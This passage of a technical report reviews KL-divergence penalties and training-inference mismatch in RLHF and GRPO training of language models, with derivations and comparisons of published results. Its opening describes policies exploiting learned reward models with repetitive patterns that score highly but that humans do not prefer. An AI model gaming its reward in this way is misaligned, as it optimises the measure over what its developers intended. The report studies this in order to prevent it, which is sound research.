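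But responses can score highly with the reward model and still be poor. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with standard PPO and observed what they call pattern collapse. The policy found response patterns that the reward model scored highly but that human judges and GPT-4 did not prefer. The collapse was not visible in the training loss, which converged smoothly, or in the reward, which kept rising. KL divergence and response length also rose, and perplexity fell as the policy became more certain of its repetitive patterns. Zheng and colleagues recommend monitoring these last three quantities instead of loss and reward.

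They then compared ways of restraining the policy. Normalising and clipping the rewards delayed the problem, but the upward trends continued. Only a penalty on KL divergence or a bonus for entropy gave lasting stability, and their final recipe, which includes a KL penalty, stayed stable for 10,000 steps. They call the penalty critical at a weight of 0.05, whereas Anthropic researchers had earlier used 0.001 and found no significant effect. The two results need not conflict, because the weights differ fifty-fold and the effect of a weight depends on the scale of the rewards: multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing the weight by ten (own remark).

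*Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) describes a search over initial weights from 0.2 to 0.4 with adaptive control. The search excluded every run that ended with a KL divergence above 20, because larger values had been associated with repetitive responses that exploited the reward. This filter is sensible, but it means the published results give little information about how often such runs fail.

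### Two estimates of the same divergence

These studies mostly treat the penalty as a single quantity with an adjustable weight. In practice, nobody can compute the exact divergence, because that would require a sum over all possible responses. Developers estimate it from sampled tokens. For each token, let r be its probability under the reference divided by its probability under the current policy. Two common estimates are

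K1 = −log r and K3 = r − 1 − log r.

Both have the same expected value, because r averages to 1 over tokens drawn from the policy. K3 is never negative and usually varies less.

Suppose the reference gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, while the policy gives the first a probability of 0.999. When the policy samples the first token, K1 is 0.69 and K3 is 0.19. When it samples the second, K1 is −6.2 and K3 is about 493. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, both average 0.685, the exact KL divergence (own arithmetic).

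Developers can subtract either KL estimate, K1 or K3, from the reward and treat it as a fixed number, so that the policy-gradient update multiplies it by ∇log π. They can also add it to the loss and differentiate it directly. Early RLHF used K1 in the reward, and GRPO popularized K3 in the loss.

The choice matters because changing the policy changes both the estimate for a given token and how often the policy samples that token. The correct gradient of the estimate's expected value includes both effects. Putting the estimate in the loss captures only the first, and putting it in the reward captures only the second.

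### What each penalty does on average

The two-action softmax model shows how much these omissions matter. As before, p is the probability of the better action, z is the logit difference, and p_ref and z_ref are the corresponding values for the reference policy. The derivative of log π with respect to z is 1 − p for the better action and −p for the other. The derivations below are original to this report and assume that every sample comes from the current policy.

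For K1 in the reward, a penalty of weight b moves z on average by

−b[p(1 − p)·log(p/p_ref) − (1 − p)p·log((1 − p)/(1 − p_ref))].

The difference between the two logarithms is z − z_ref, so this equals −b p(1 − p)(z − z_ref), the exact penalty from the earlier two-action model.

When K1 is in the loss, the derivative of the estimate is the derivative of log π. Its average is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0, so the penalty has no effect on average.

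For K3 in the loss, the derivative of the estimate is (1 − r) times the derivative of log π. The derivative of log π averages to zero over the policy, so only the term with r contributes. Multiplying by r turns an average over the policy into an average over the reference, and the reference average of the derivative of log π is p_ref(1 − p) − (1 − p_ref)p = p_ref − p. The penalty therefore moves z by −b(p − p_ref).

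When K3 is in the reward, its logarithm contributes the same pull as K1, but the r term now has the opposite sign. The total is b(p − p_ref) − b p(1 − p)(z − z_ref).

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, derive the corresponding gradients for full responses and test all four placements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with fresh samples for every update and penalty weights of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The next table combines their results with the two-action model for b = 1 and z_ref = 0. Since the table's values of z are positive, a negative number means a pull back towards the reference.

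| Placement | Mean effect on z | At z = 1 | At z = 5 | At z = 10 | Training in Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in reward | −b p(1 − p)(z − z_ref) | −0.20 | −0.033 | −0.0005 | Stable |
| K1 in loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Unstable at several weights |
| K3 in loss | −b(p − p_ref) | −0.23 | −0.49 | −0.50 | Stable |
| K3 in reward | b(p − p_ref) − b p(1 − p)(z − z_ref) | +0.03 | +0.46 | +0.50 | Partial or complete collapse at every weight |

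The formulas agree with the general results of Shah and colleagues, who show that K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient and that K1 in the loss gives a gradient that averages to zero. At each token, K3 in the loss gives the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the policy, except that the preceding tokens come from the policy rather than the reference. K3 in the reward gives the correct gradient minus this one.

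Because of that sign, training with K3 in the reward pushes the policy outward in the two-action model, increasing its opposite-direction divergence from the reference. Unlike the usual divergence, this one has no upper limit, because it grows roughly in proportion to z. At p = 0.999, K1 is negative for the rare token, so subtracting it from the reward gives that token a bonus of about 6.2b and makes it more common. Subtracting K3 penalises the same token by 493b, which makes it rarer and the next penalty larger.

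With a reward difference of 1 and b = 0.1, z eventually grows by about 0.05 per unit of time. It reaches about 52 after 1,000 units, compared with 6.9 without the penalty. The penalty can also push the policy towards the worse action. If z starts below about −3.3, the penalty pushes it down more strongly than the reward pushes it up, and the probability of the better action falls to zero. A larger weight raises this threshold, to about −1.7 for b = 1. The differential equation itself diverges in this model, so a smaller learning rate would only delay the failure.

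The pull of K3 in the loss does not fade as z grows, so it holds the policy much closer to the reference than an exact penalty of the same weight. For a reward difference of 1 and b = 0.05, the equilibrium is at z = 20 with the exact penalty but at about 3.7 with K3 in the loss. The weights of 0.001 and 0.01 that did not stabilise *Kevin* correspond to equilibria of 1,000 and 100 with the exact penalty, but only about 7.6 and 5.3 with K3 in the loss. Even with K3, the worse action would have a probability of only 0.0005 or 0.005, so either form would allow a nearly deterministic policy at these weights.

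The drift at infinity is zero for all four placements, since p(1 − p)z tends to 0 and |p − p_ref| is at most 1. The Borkar–Meyn criterion therefore fails for all four and cannot distinguish the penalty that pulls the policy back from the one that drives it away.

Adding the same estimate to both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient. In the table, the two K3 rows add up to the K1-in-reward row. Shah and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B for 150 steps at a weight of 0.1, and all the correct combinations outperformed K3 in the loss alone.

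### What averages leave out

K1 in the loss has no effect on average, so training should behave as if there were no penalty. Yet Llama became unstable at penalty weights of 0.05, 0.3 and 1, though not at 0.1. Shah and colleagues suggest that the penalty adds noise to the updates. They describe the Qwen run at 0.1 as unstable in a figure caption but stable in the text.

That noise can be large because K1 in the loss subtracts b from the advantage of every sampled token. In their setup, a response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other four responses to the prompt. In an example of my own, if one of five responses is correct, its advantage is 1 and the others have −0.25. With b = 1, these become 0 and −1.25, so the update stops raising the probability of the correct response and strongly lowers that of the wrong ones. The extra terms cancel over many batches, but each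 update is large. This explanation fits a weight of 1 better than a weight of 0.05. Llama was stable at 0.1 but not at 0.05, so chance may also have played a part.

Noise matters for K3 too. At z = 10 the policy samples the worse action about once in 22,000 tries, and almost all of the mean effect comes from those rare samples. Each one produces a very large update, inward for K3 in the loss and outward for K3 in the reward. The variance of these updates grows roughly like exp(z), whereas the Borkar–Meyn theorem allows only quadratic growth. Between the rare samples, K3 in the loss exerts almost no pull, and gradient clipping would shrink the large corrections from those samples (own calculation). The steady pull of −0.50 in the table is therefore a poor guide to a short run that starts far from the reference. It is more useful near z = 3 or 4, where the worse action still appears every few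 dozen samples.

An early token in a response also affects the divergence at all later positions. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that a penalty in the loss ignores this effect. Suppose a policy has learned an unusual opening, after which every continuation is unlikely under the reference. The correct gradient penalises the opening for the divergence over the whole continuation, but a penalty in the loss only compares the opening's own probability under the policy and the reference. The two-action model cannot show this difference because its responses have a single token.

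Putting the K1 penalty in the reward is the correct placement, but it can still fail when the algorithm rescales rewards. Yao and colleagues tried it in GRPO with models of 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters and report that all three collapsed. Shah and colleagues found this placement stable, but the algorithms in their main experiments did not divide rewards by the group's standard deviation. GRPO does, and Yao and colleagues show that the penalty then changes the group's mean and standard deviation, which distorts the objective.

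The distortion is greatest when all responses to a prompt earn the same reward. Suppose four correct responses have summed log-ratios of 2, 3, 5 and 10. Without a penalty, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. Subtracting 0.001 times these sums from the rewards gives a standard deviation of about 0.003, and dividing by it produces advantages of about 0.97, 0.65, 0 and −1.62. A weight of one in a million would give the same advantages, because when the rewards are equal, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight (own arithmetic).

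Yao and colleagues instead compute GRPO's advantage from the original reward and then subtract the penalty. Each token's advantage falls by b times the sum of log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. With the largest model, this method had the highest pass@16 score (the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct) on all six mathematics benchmarks. On AIME 2024, for example, it scored 63.9%, compared with 51.3% for K3 in the loss. With the 4-billion-parameter model, it scored highest on only two of the six.

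### Old samples

Large training systems often generate responses and update the policy in parallel, so the responses come from a policy that is several updates old. None of the four placements then has the correct average gradient, and the average gradient of K1 in the loss is no longer zero. If the samples come from an older policy, whose probability was p_old instead of p, and the algorithm does not reweight them, the average effect on z is b(p − p_old). The penalty therefore pushes the policy further in whichever direction it has moved since sampling, and the push grows with the distance (own derivation).

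Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 in this way on the Countdown number puzzle, at three levels of delay and with a penalty weight of 0.005. Training was unstable with no penalty, K1 in the loss, or K3 in the reward. It was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on mathematics problems. This is the best evidence in the paper that a KL penalty can prevent a failure. In the experiments with fresh samples, training did not fail in this way without a penalty, and lower weights on the stable penalties gave better results.

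Shah and colleagues recommend K1 in the reward over K3 in the loss because it also produced better models. After 250 steps with a penalty weight of 0.05, Qwen's average relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's were 16% and 4%.

They attribute the advantage to the correct gradient, but the comparison does not isolate that cause. At equal weights, K3 in the loss restrains the policy more strongly than K1 in the reward, at least in the two-action model, and both penalties gave better results as their weights fell. K1 in the reward may therefore have done better partly because it was the weaker penalty. Their measurements of Qwen fit this explanation, since the policy trained with K3 in the loss stayed closer to the reference when divergence was measured in the opposite direction, and the policy trained with K1 in the reward had lower entropy.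 A fairer test would compare the two at weights that produce the same divergence (own assessment).

### A threshold for the penalty weight

Reward and accuracy do not measure everything that a KL penalty preserves. Many prompts have several equally good answers that receive the same reward. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied how training with or without a KL penalty, which they call an anchor, affects the model's preferences among such answers.

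The experiments used small four-layer transformers trained to predict sequences from artificial random processes. The main setup has six tokens, which we can call A1, A2, B1, B2, C1 and C2. At certain points the model must choose a token, and it receives a reward if the token's letter matches a hidden state of the process. The digit does not affect the reward, but the original model gives 1 or 2 a higher probability depending on the sequence so far.

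The optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight b is

π*(a) ∝ π_ref(a) exp(q(a)/b),

where q(a) is the expected reward of token a. A1 and A2 have the same expected reward, so the exponential factor cancels from their ratio. If the reference considers A1 three times as likely as A2, the optimal policy does too, whatever the value of b. The weight only determines how strongly the policy prefers one letter to another. Without a penalty, every way of dividing probability between A1 and A2 is equally good.

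Li and colleagues compared the log-odds between the two digits before and after 5,000 steps of training. A slope of 1 means that the policy has kept the reference's preferences, and a slope of 0 means that it ignores them. With weights of 0.04 or more, the slope stayed between 0.93 and 1.02. Without a penalty it fell to 0.43 under GRPO, and each letter came to use almost always the same digit, whatever the sequence. For GRPO, the change from one outcome to the other happened at a weight between 0.003 and 0.02. (The study used the exact KL divergence, so errors from K1 and K3 played no part.)

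In the unpenalised runs, the policy lost a preference that the reward did not measure. Li and colleagues call this a collapse, although the reward did not fall. They repeated these runs with eight random seeds for each of three pretrained models, using both GRPO and the exact gradient, and all 48 runs ended the same way. The exact gradient has no sampling noise, yet it produced a slope of only 0.12, so the drift was responsible.

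Their explanation is that all sequences share the same weights. A slight tendency towards one digit shifts the preferences for every sequence at once, and this shift reinforces itself while the model is still learning which letter to choose. The shared weights also help the penalty undo the shift. Suppose the shift has added 5 to the log-odds of digit 1 everywhere. For a sequence where the reference had no preference, the pull back is only about 0.03b, because the policy is already nearly certain. Where the reference preferred digit 2 by 5, the log-odds are now zero, and the pull is about 1.25b (own arithmetic from the paper's formula). This stronger pull moves the shared weights back for all the other sequences too, as the second prompt did in the earlier example of two prompts with one weight.

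The threshold is probably not a universal constant. The optimal policy keeps the reference's preferences for every positive b, so a very weak penalty might restore them if training continued long enough. The pull is proportional to b, and a run of 5,000 steps may end too soon (own inference). Experiments with language models are consistent with this. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on a version of the task with letters. With weights of at least 0.3, the log-odds overshot and returned to the reference's values within 1,000 steps. In the one run they continued at a weight of 0.04, the return took up to 10,000 steps.

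Without a penalty, the language models also behaved differently, exaggerating their original preferences rather than settling on one digit. Their log-odds grew by a factor of ten to twenty. Li and colleagues cannot explain why small transformers and language models move away from their original preferences in opposite directions. The penalty restored those preferences in both cases, but the task was artificial and involved a single decision, so the size of the effect in ordinary fine-tuning is unknown.

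In the small transformers, the KL divergence alone would not have revealed how far the policies had moved from the reference's preferences between digits. At a divergence of about 0.38, which the penalised runs also reached, the unpenalised policies had already moved further from those preferences than any penalised policy. The KL divergence also counts changes that increase the reward, so it can stay moderate while the policy changes in a way that matters.

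### Dropping the penalty or keeping it

Many recent recipes for training on verifiable rewards set the KL penalty's weight to zero. Li and colleagues give weights of 0.04 and 0.001 for two earlier DeepSeek recipes; the first is above their threshold and the second is below it. Without the penalty, developers don't have to store and run the reference model, and the policy can explore more freely. The failure that Zheng and colleagues described is also less of a concern, because an automatic check of a mathematical answer is harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

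Some results support training without a KL penalty. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, using fresh samples, the run without a penalty performed best. But the comparison depends on the model, even within one study. Yao and colleagues found that with the 30-billion-parameter model, GRPO without a penalty beat GRPO with a K3 penalty in the loss on all six benchmarks. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the penalized version won on all six, raising the AIME 2024 score from 29.4% to 46.5%. With the smallest model, each version won on three.

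The argument for keeping a penalty is strongest when the reward comes from a learned model, when the samples are old, or when developers want to preserve behaviour that the reward ignores. Even then, a penalty does not guarantee stability. The on-policy GRPO run with a penalty weight of 0.001 failed near step 900. Shah and colleagues compared stable penalties over only 250 steps, so their results do not rule out a later failure.

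Some developers compromise by periodically replacing the reference with the current policy. Shah and colleagues note that such resets can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves between resets but not over the whole run. In the two-action model with an exact penalty, each reset moves the equilibrium outwards by D/b, so the logit difference again grows without limit as the number of resets increases (own calculation).

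## Sudden collapse in GRPO training when training and inference engines disagree

Samples from an older policy give the wrong average gradient, and the same problem can arise even when the sampling and training policies have identical weights. Large training systems generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. This training–inference mismatch often grows as runs of GRPO and similar algorithms suddenly collapse, but researchers disagree about whether it causes the collapses.

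### Why identical weights give different probabilities

Inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang generate text quickly, while training engines such as FSDP and Megatron compute gradients. Both evaluate the same mathematical function, but they add numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language-model training, cannot represent 257 and rounds it to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 equals 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) equals 258 (own example). Most software computes long sums in a more precise format, which makes the discrepancies smaller, but they still pass through dozens of layers.

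*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces the mismatch to two sources. The engines use different kernels, the low-level programs that run on the graphics processor. A single kernel may also split its sums differently depending on the batch size, so a token's probability can depend on which other requests the processor handles at the same time. In one example, after Qwen3-8B had written "The problem states", the most likely next token in the inference engine was "that". With the same weights, the training engine instead gave a probability of 0.56 to a colon and a line break.

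Most tokens differ far less, especially when the model is confident. Let p be a token's probability in the training engine and q its probability in the inference engine. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the ratio of the two as

p/q = p + (1 − p)e^ε,

where ε is the difference between the log-odds that the engines assign to the token. If ε = 1, the ratio is 2.55 for a token with p = 0.1 but only 1.017 for one with p = 0.99 (own arithmetic). In their measurements, the typical size of ε hardly depended on p.

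The disagreement between the engines depended strongly on the model's architecture. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer sends a token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts a layer selects, and that change affects every later layer. Yu and colleagues compared a mixture-of-experts model from the Qwen1.5 family with a dense one, which has no such selection. The two engines' logits differed by more than 0.5 in 9.87% of cases for the mixture-of-experts model and in 0.003% for the dense one. At 92% of the positions checked, the engines selected different experts in at least one of 24 layers. Routing explains only part of the disagreement, because even where the engines selected all the same experts, the differences were about three times as large as in the dense model.

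### A bias that bounded iterates do not remove

Let π be the policy as the training engine computes it and μ the policy as the inference engine computes it. Training should average R(y)∇log π(y) over responses drawn from π, but the responses come from μ. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, show that the resulting error in the average update is

bias(x) = E[(μ(y)/π(y) − 1) R(y) ∇log π(y)],

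where the expectation is over responses from π. The error depends on the weights x and does not average to zero, so it is part of the drift.

The ODE method still applies if the iterates are bounded, but they now follow dx/dt = h(x) + bias(x), whose equilibria can lie far from those of h. Suppose two actions each earn a reward of 1, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and an exact KL penalty of weight 0.01 holds the policy near the reference. The best policy has a logit difference of z = 0. If the inference engine adds 0.05 to the logit difference, the mismatch adds q − p to the drift, where p and q here are the probabilities that the training and inference engines give the first action. The policy then settles at z ≈ 4.9, where the first action has a probability of 0.99 (own calculation). The iterates stay bounded throughout, and projecting them onto a larger or smaller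 set would not bring the equilibrium back to zero.

Subtracting the average reward would cancel the error in this example, since both advantages would be zero. In longer responses, part of the error remains, because after the first few tokens the expected reward depends on what the model has already written, so the advantages no longer average to zero at each position (own derivation).

### A collapse near step 300

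*Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a collapse of this kind. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems, with 64 problems per batch, 16 responses per problem, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and no KL penalty. They used RLOO, a close relative of GRPO that subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same problem and does not divide by the standard deviation. They made one update per batch, so ratio clipping never took effect.

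The mismatch is the average absolute difference between the log-probabilities that the two engines assign to each complete response. Validation accuracy collapsed at around step 300, and the mismatch rose sharply at about the same time. The gradient norm also rose, despite being clipped at 1 before each update.

The weights had barely moved, as in the on-policy collapses described earlier. If the optimiser was AdamW with its usual constants, no weight changed by more than about 0.0022 in 300 updates, not counting weight decay (own calculation).

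Zhang and colleagues argue that the true gradient should shrink as the model fits its training problems, so a growing gradient norm must reflect noise. But the norm would also grow if the bias grew or if the model moved to a region where the objective is steeper. The larger-batch test described earlier, run from a checkpoint before step 300, would have distinguished noise from these two causes (own remark).

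The timing of the collapse does not follow the number of passes through the data. Training on a quarter of the problems repeats each one more often, yet the run collapsed later than with the full set. With 2.5% of the problems, the run still improved for 300 steps.

### Lower learning rates

With a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁶, the mismatch stayed small for much longer. The lower rate also changed the pattern of training, not just its speed. The run at 10⁻⁶ improved steadily and then collapsed, while the run at 10⁻⁷ had a sudden surge at around step 1,500.

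Zhang and colleagues explain the benefit with a standard inequality. If the objective J has a gradient with Lipschitz constant L, one update with learning rate η raises J on average by at least

η(1 − Lη/2)|∇J|² + η(1 − Lη)∇J·bias − (Lη²/2)(variance + |bias|²).

Reducing η tenfold reduces the first two terms about tenfold but the last one a hundredfold. A lower learning rate therefore protects against noise but not against the first-order effect of the bias, which shrinks only as fast as the progress does.

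Using a low learning rate from the start wastes time, so the schedule keeps the initial rate for a set number of steps, then halves it at that same interval until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. For the 4-billion-parameter model, intervals of 125 and 204 steps kept training stable, while an interval of 250 only postponed the collapse.

The schedule also provides the smaller-step test described earlier. With a period of 204, the sum of the step sizes takes until about step 396 to reach the level at which the constant-rate run collapsed (own arithmetic). Stability well beyond that step suggests that noise or overshooting contributed to the collapse. At the constant rate of 10⁻⁷, the sum reaches that level at step 3,000, so stability at step 1,500 would be weak evidence of this.

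Zhang and colleagues use response length to choose the period in advance. The average length rose from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few steps, at around step 110 for the 4-billion-parameter model and step 90 for an 8-billion-parameter one. They recommend a period of about 1.8 times the step at which this surge occurs, a factor based on tests of three periods on each of the two models. With the larger model, a period of 160 steps worked best, and one of 204 led to falling accuracy on a competition test. Decaying early did little harm, so a developer who is unsure of the factor can choose a shorter period.

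### An error bound that grows with the square of length

Zhang and colleagues connect length to mismatch with a theorem. Suppose that at every position the two engines' next-token distributions differ by at most Δ in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of tokens. Suppose also that the gradient of each token's log-probability has norm at most B, and that rewards are 0 or 1. For responses of at most T tokens, the bias then satisfies

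|bias| ≤ 2BΔT².

One factor of T appears in the bound because small differences between the engines accumulate, so the two distributions over complete responses can differ by up to TΔ. The other comes from a response's gradient, which is a sum of up to T terms, each of norm at most B. Tripling the length therefore raises the bound ninefold.

This upper limit is loose for long responses. Neither average gradient can exceed BT, however much the engines disagree, so the bias cannot exceed 2BT. The theorem improves on this limit only when T is below 1/Δ. Even if Δ were as small as 0.001, the theorem would add nothing for responses longer than 1,000 tokens, and Δ has to cover the worst token in any context (own remark). The theorem makes it plausible that long responses are riskier, but it does not predict how much the bias grew during the surge. Other causes are also possible, because the collapse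 came almost 200 steps after the surge.

Response length more directly affects importance sampling, one of the standard corrections. Importance sampling multiplies each contribution to the gradient by π/μ, which removes the bias if the ratio covers the complete response. If the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average squared weight of a complete response is about 12 for 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 for 4,000 tokens (own calculation). A few responses would then dominate each update.

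In practice, developers limit the ratios. Truncated importance sampling replaces any ratio above a cap with the cap, while masked importance sampling drops the contribution of any token or response whose ratio is above it. Both methods can use the ratio of a single token or a complete response. Zhang and colleagues tried several versions with a cap of 2. All of them prolonged training, but only truncating single-token ratios prevented collapse, and most of the others collapsed more severely than the uncorrected run. Adding the learning-rate schedule to single-token masking made that version stable too.

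### Cause or symptom

Based on the learning-rate experiments, Zhang and colleagues describe the mismatch as an effect of optimisation. They suggest that late in training the weights enter regions where the network amplifies rounding errors, perhaps because the objective is more sharply curved there. They call this a hypothesis and did not measure the curvature.

Other researchers treat numerical error as a cause in its own right. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* tests this by removing the mismatch. Its inference engine, VeXact, shares the training engine's model code and uses kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, so the two engines compute bit-identical probabilities for every token.

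The first experiments used REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with one update per batch. The run with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and the ordinary vLLM engine began to degrade after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its validation reward from 0.293 to 0.067. The run with VeXact kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and a validation reward of 0.534. A dense model with 1.7 billion parameters showed the same contrast.

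The second set used GRPO with the dense model and several updates per batch. With several updates, GRPO needs each token's probability at sampling time to compute its ratio. A developer can take this probability from the inference engine or recompute it in the training engine. Both choices failed. With recomputed probabilities, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. With the inference engine's probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.4 and did not collapse further. With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93. Runs with two other random seeds, another dataset and a Llama model supported the same conclusion.

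Recomputing the probabilities also hid the problem, because the ratio then compares the training engine with itself. K1 and K3 estimates of how far the policy had moved from the sampling policy stayed close to those of the healthy run for 700 steps, while the reward was already falling. Taking the probabilities from the inference engine reveals the mismatch but does not remove it, because the update still improves the policy as the training engine computes it. In a short test, the probabilities of 17.3% of sampled tokens changed in the opposite direction to their advantage. With VeXact, none did. This is surprising because tokens share weights, so an update for one can lower the probability of another even with exact arithmetic (own remark).

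*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025), by Penghui Qi and colleagues, proposes a simpler numerical remedy, replacing BF16 with FP16. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 uses three more of them for precision, so its resolution is eight times finer and its range is narrower. Later papers credit the switch with more stable training. However, when Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment in FP16, training collapsed much as before. Their learning-rate schedule stabilised the FP16 run too.

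VeXact removes the mismatch without changing the algorithm or the learning rate, so it shows that those runs would not have failed as they did without the mismatch, but not why the mismatch grew. The learning-rate experiments change the updates and keep the engines the same, so they show that the size of the mismatch depends on the path of the weights, but not that the mismatch is harmless. The FP16 experiment reduces the mismatch without removing it, so its collapse could still have a numerical cause.

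Both accounts can be right if mismatch and optimisation reinforce each other. For example, if the intended drift is −x and the mismatch adds a bias of 0.1x², which is negligible near zero, the combined drift points towards zero when x is below 10 and away from it when x is above 10. The next table gives rough escape times for a run that starts near zero, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 15. I estimated them using Kramers' formula for the time noise takes to push a particle over a barrier.

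| Step size | Bias | Typical number of updates before x escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1x² | A few hundred |
| 0.1 | 0.05x² | About 24,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.1x² | More than a billion |
| 0.1 | None | Never escapes to infinity |

Removing the bias prevents the failure, and a smaller step also prevents it for practical purposes, but halving the bias only delays it. In this model, a partial remedy such as FP16 could appear to succeed in one study and fail in another, depending on how long and how noisy the runs are.

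The results rule out the more extreme versions of each account. Removing the mismatch rescued the VeXact runs, so the mismatch is not only a by-product of a failure with another cause. A lower learning rate kept it small, so it is not a fixed background error either. One missing experiment is to run Zhang and colleagues' setup with VeXact past step 300. If training collapsed without any mismatch, that would show that optimisation alone can produce this failure.

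### A few tokens with very different probabilities

The average difference between the two engines' token probabilities can hide the most harmful disagreements. *LongCat-Next* (2026), which describes a model that represents text, images and sound as tokens, reports that responses often broke down during GRPO training when the engines disagreed severely on a few tokens or even one. Such a token could have a probability above 0.4 in the inference engine and as little as 0.01 in the training engine, while the other tokens in the response differed by about 0.001 on average.

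A gap from 0.4 to 0.01 is a difference of about 4.2 in log-odds (own arithmetic). Yu and colleagues found a maximum difference of 2.13 in about 12 million tokens from their dense model, but 19.4 in the mixture-of-experts model.

The developers propose that collapse begins when the inference engine samples a token to which the training engine assigns very low probability. The rest of the response builds on that token and becomes garbled. In their account, garbled responses then enter the training data and make similar tokens more likely in later batches, so entropy rises sharply and the reward falls. Their evidence is a plot in which the number of responses with a gap above 0.4 rises together with entropy, the gradient norm and the overall mismatch. The plot supports this mechanism but does not establish which causes which, since a policy that is already failing may also produce more of these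 tokens.

Truncated and masked ratios delayed the explosion by only a few steps. This may be because the garbled tokens that follow the anomalous token have ratios close to 1 and keep their full weight. The anomalous token itself has a ratio of 0.01/0.4, or 0.025, so a single-token correction already reduces its weight to one fortieth, and a cap on large ratios does not affect it. Averaging the ratios over the response does not help either, because one anomalous token among 1,000 normal ones changes their geometric mean by only 0.4% (own explanation and arithmetic).

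The developers therefore discard a whole response if the two engines' probabilities for any token differ by more than a threshold. They also discard responses whose entropy is far above the batch average. They report that the filters stabilised training, but they used both together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

### What the remedies change

The next table groups the remedies by their effect on the bias, the noise and the step size. The last column gives results from Yu and colleagues, who trained a Qwen1.5 mixture-of-experts model on grade-school mathematics and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks and three random seeds. The model scored 28.9% before this training.

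| Remedy | Bias | Noise | Step size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Remains | Unchanged | Unchanged | 31.0% |
| Exact single-token ratios | Removed for each token given the preceding text | Can rise greatly | Unchanged | 32.5% |
| Single-token ratios truncated at 2 | Partly removed | Lower than with exact ratios | Unchanged | 31.4% |
| Single-token ratios masked outside an interval | Partly removed | Lower than with exact ratios | Unchanged | 34.2% |
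| Single-token ratios with a cap that depends on confidence | Partly removed | Lower than with exact ratios | Unchanged | 34.8% |
| Masking by the ratio of the whole response | Partly removed, including errors in the preceding text | Lower than with exact whole-response ratios | Unchanged | 31.2% |
| FP16 | Reduced at its source | No added noise | Unchanged | 31.0% |
| Vocabulary pruning | Reduced for very rare tokens | Reduced for very rare tokens | Unchanged | Not tested |
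| Identical kernels (VeXact) | Removed at its source | No added noise | Unchanged | Not tested |
| Learning-rate decay | Remains, relative to progress | Smaller effect | Reduced | Not tested |

Correcting with exact ratios reduces bias but adds noise. On a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues found that their upper bound on the error of the gradient estimate was more than twenty times as large with exact ratios as without correction. Ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance.

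A fixed cap of 2 limits this variance, but it mostly affects low-probability tokens, because the same log-odds difference changes their ratios more. Yu and colleagues instead cap the ratio at 1 + 2.3(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, so the cap is 3.07 at p = 0.1 and 1.23 at p = 0.9 (own arithmetic). In their measurements, this left less bias than the fixed cap (0.0064 vs. 0.0078) and added less variance than exact ratios (0.0081 vs. 0.0132).

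A badly chosen correction can be worse than none, because the bias it introduces can itself ruin a run. Lowering the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13 reduced accuracy to 8.9%, and raising small weights to a minimum value as well reduced it to 6.0%. Both scores are far below the untrained model's.

The confidence-dependent cap had the highest average on all three models that Yu and colleagues tested, though the margins were small. For Qwen3-30B-A3B it scored 69.9%, compared with 69.1% for the fixed cap and 68.3% without correction. Even without correction, all three models finished with higher averages than they started with. The study therefore compares accuracy in runs that did not collapse, and a correction that adds a point of accuracy in these runs may not prevent collapse in a longer one.

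Vocabulary pruning changes the objective instead of reweighting the samples. At each position, Li and colleagues exclude every token whose probability is below about 2.3 millionths of the top token's, both when sampling and when computing gradients. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with RLOO and responses of up to 16,384 tokens. Without correction, the KL divergence between the engines rose sharply early on and training collapsed, while pruning kept training stable. Pruning combined with masked ratios gave the best result on the AIME 2025 competition problems, 26.55% above the uncorrected run's peak.

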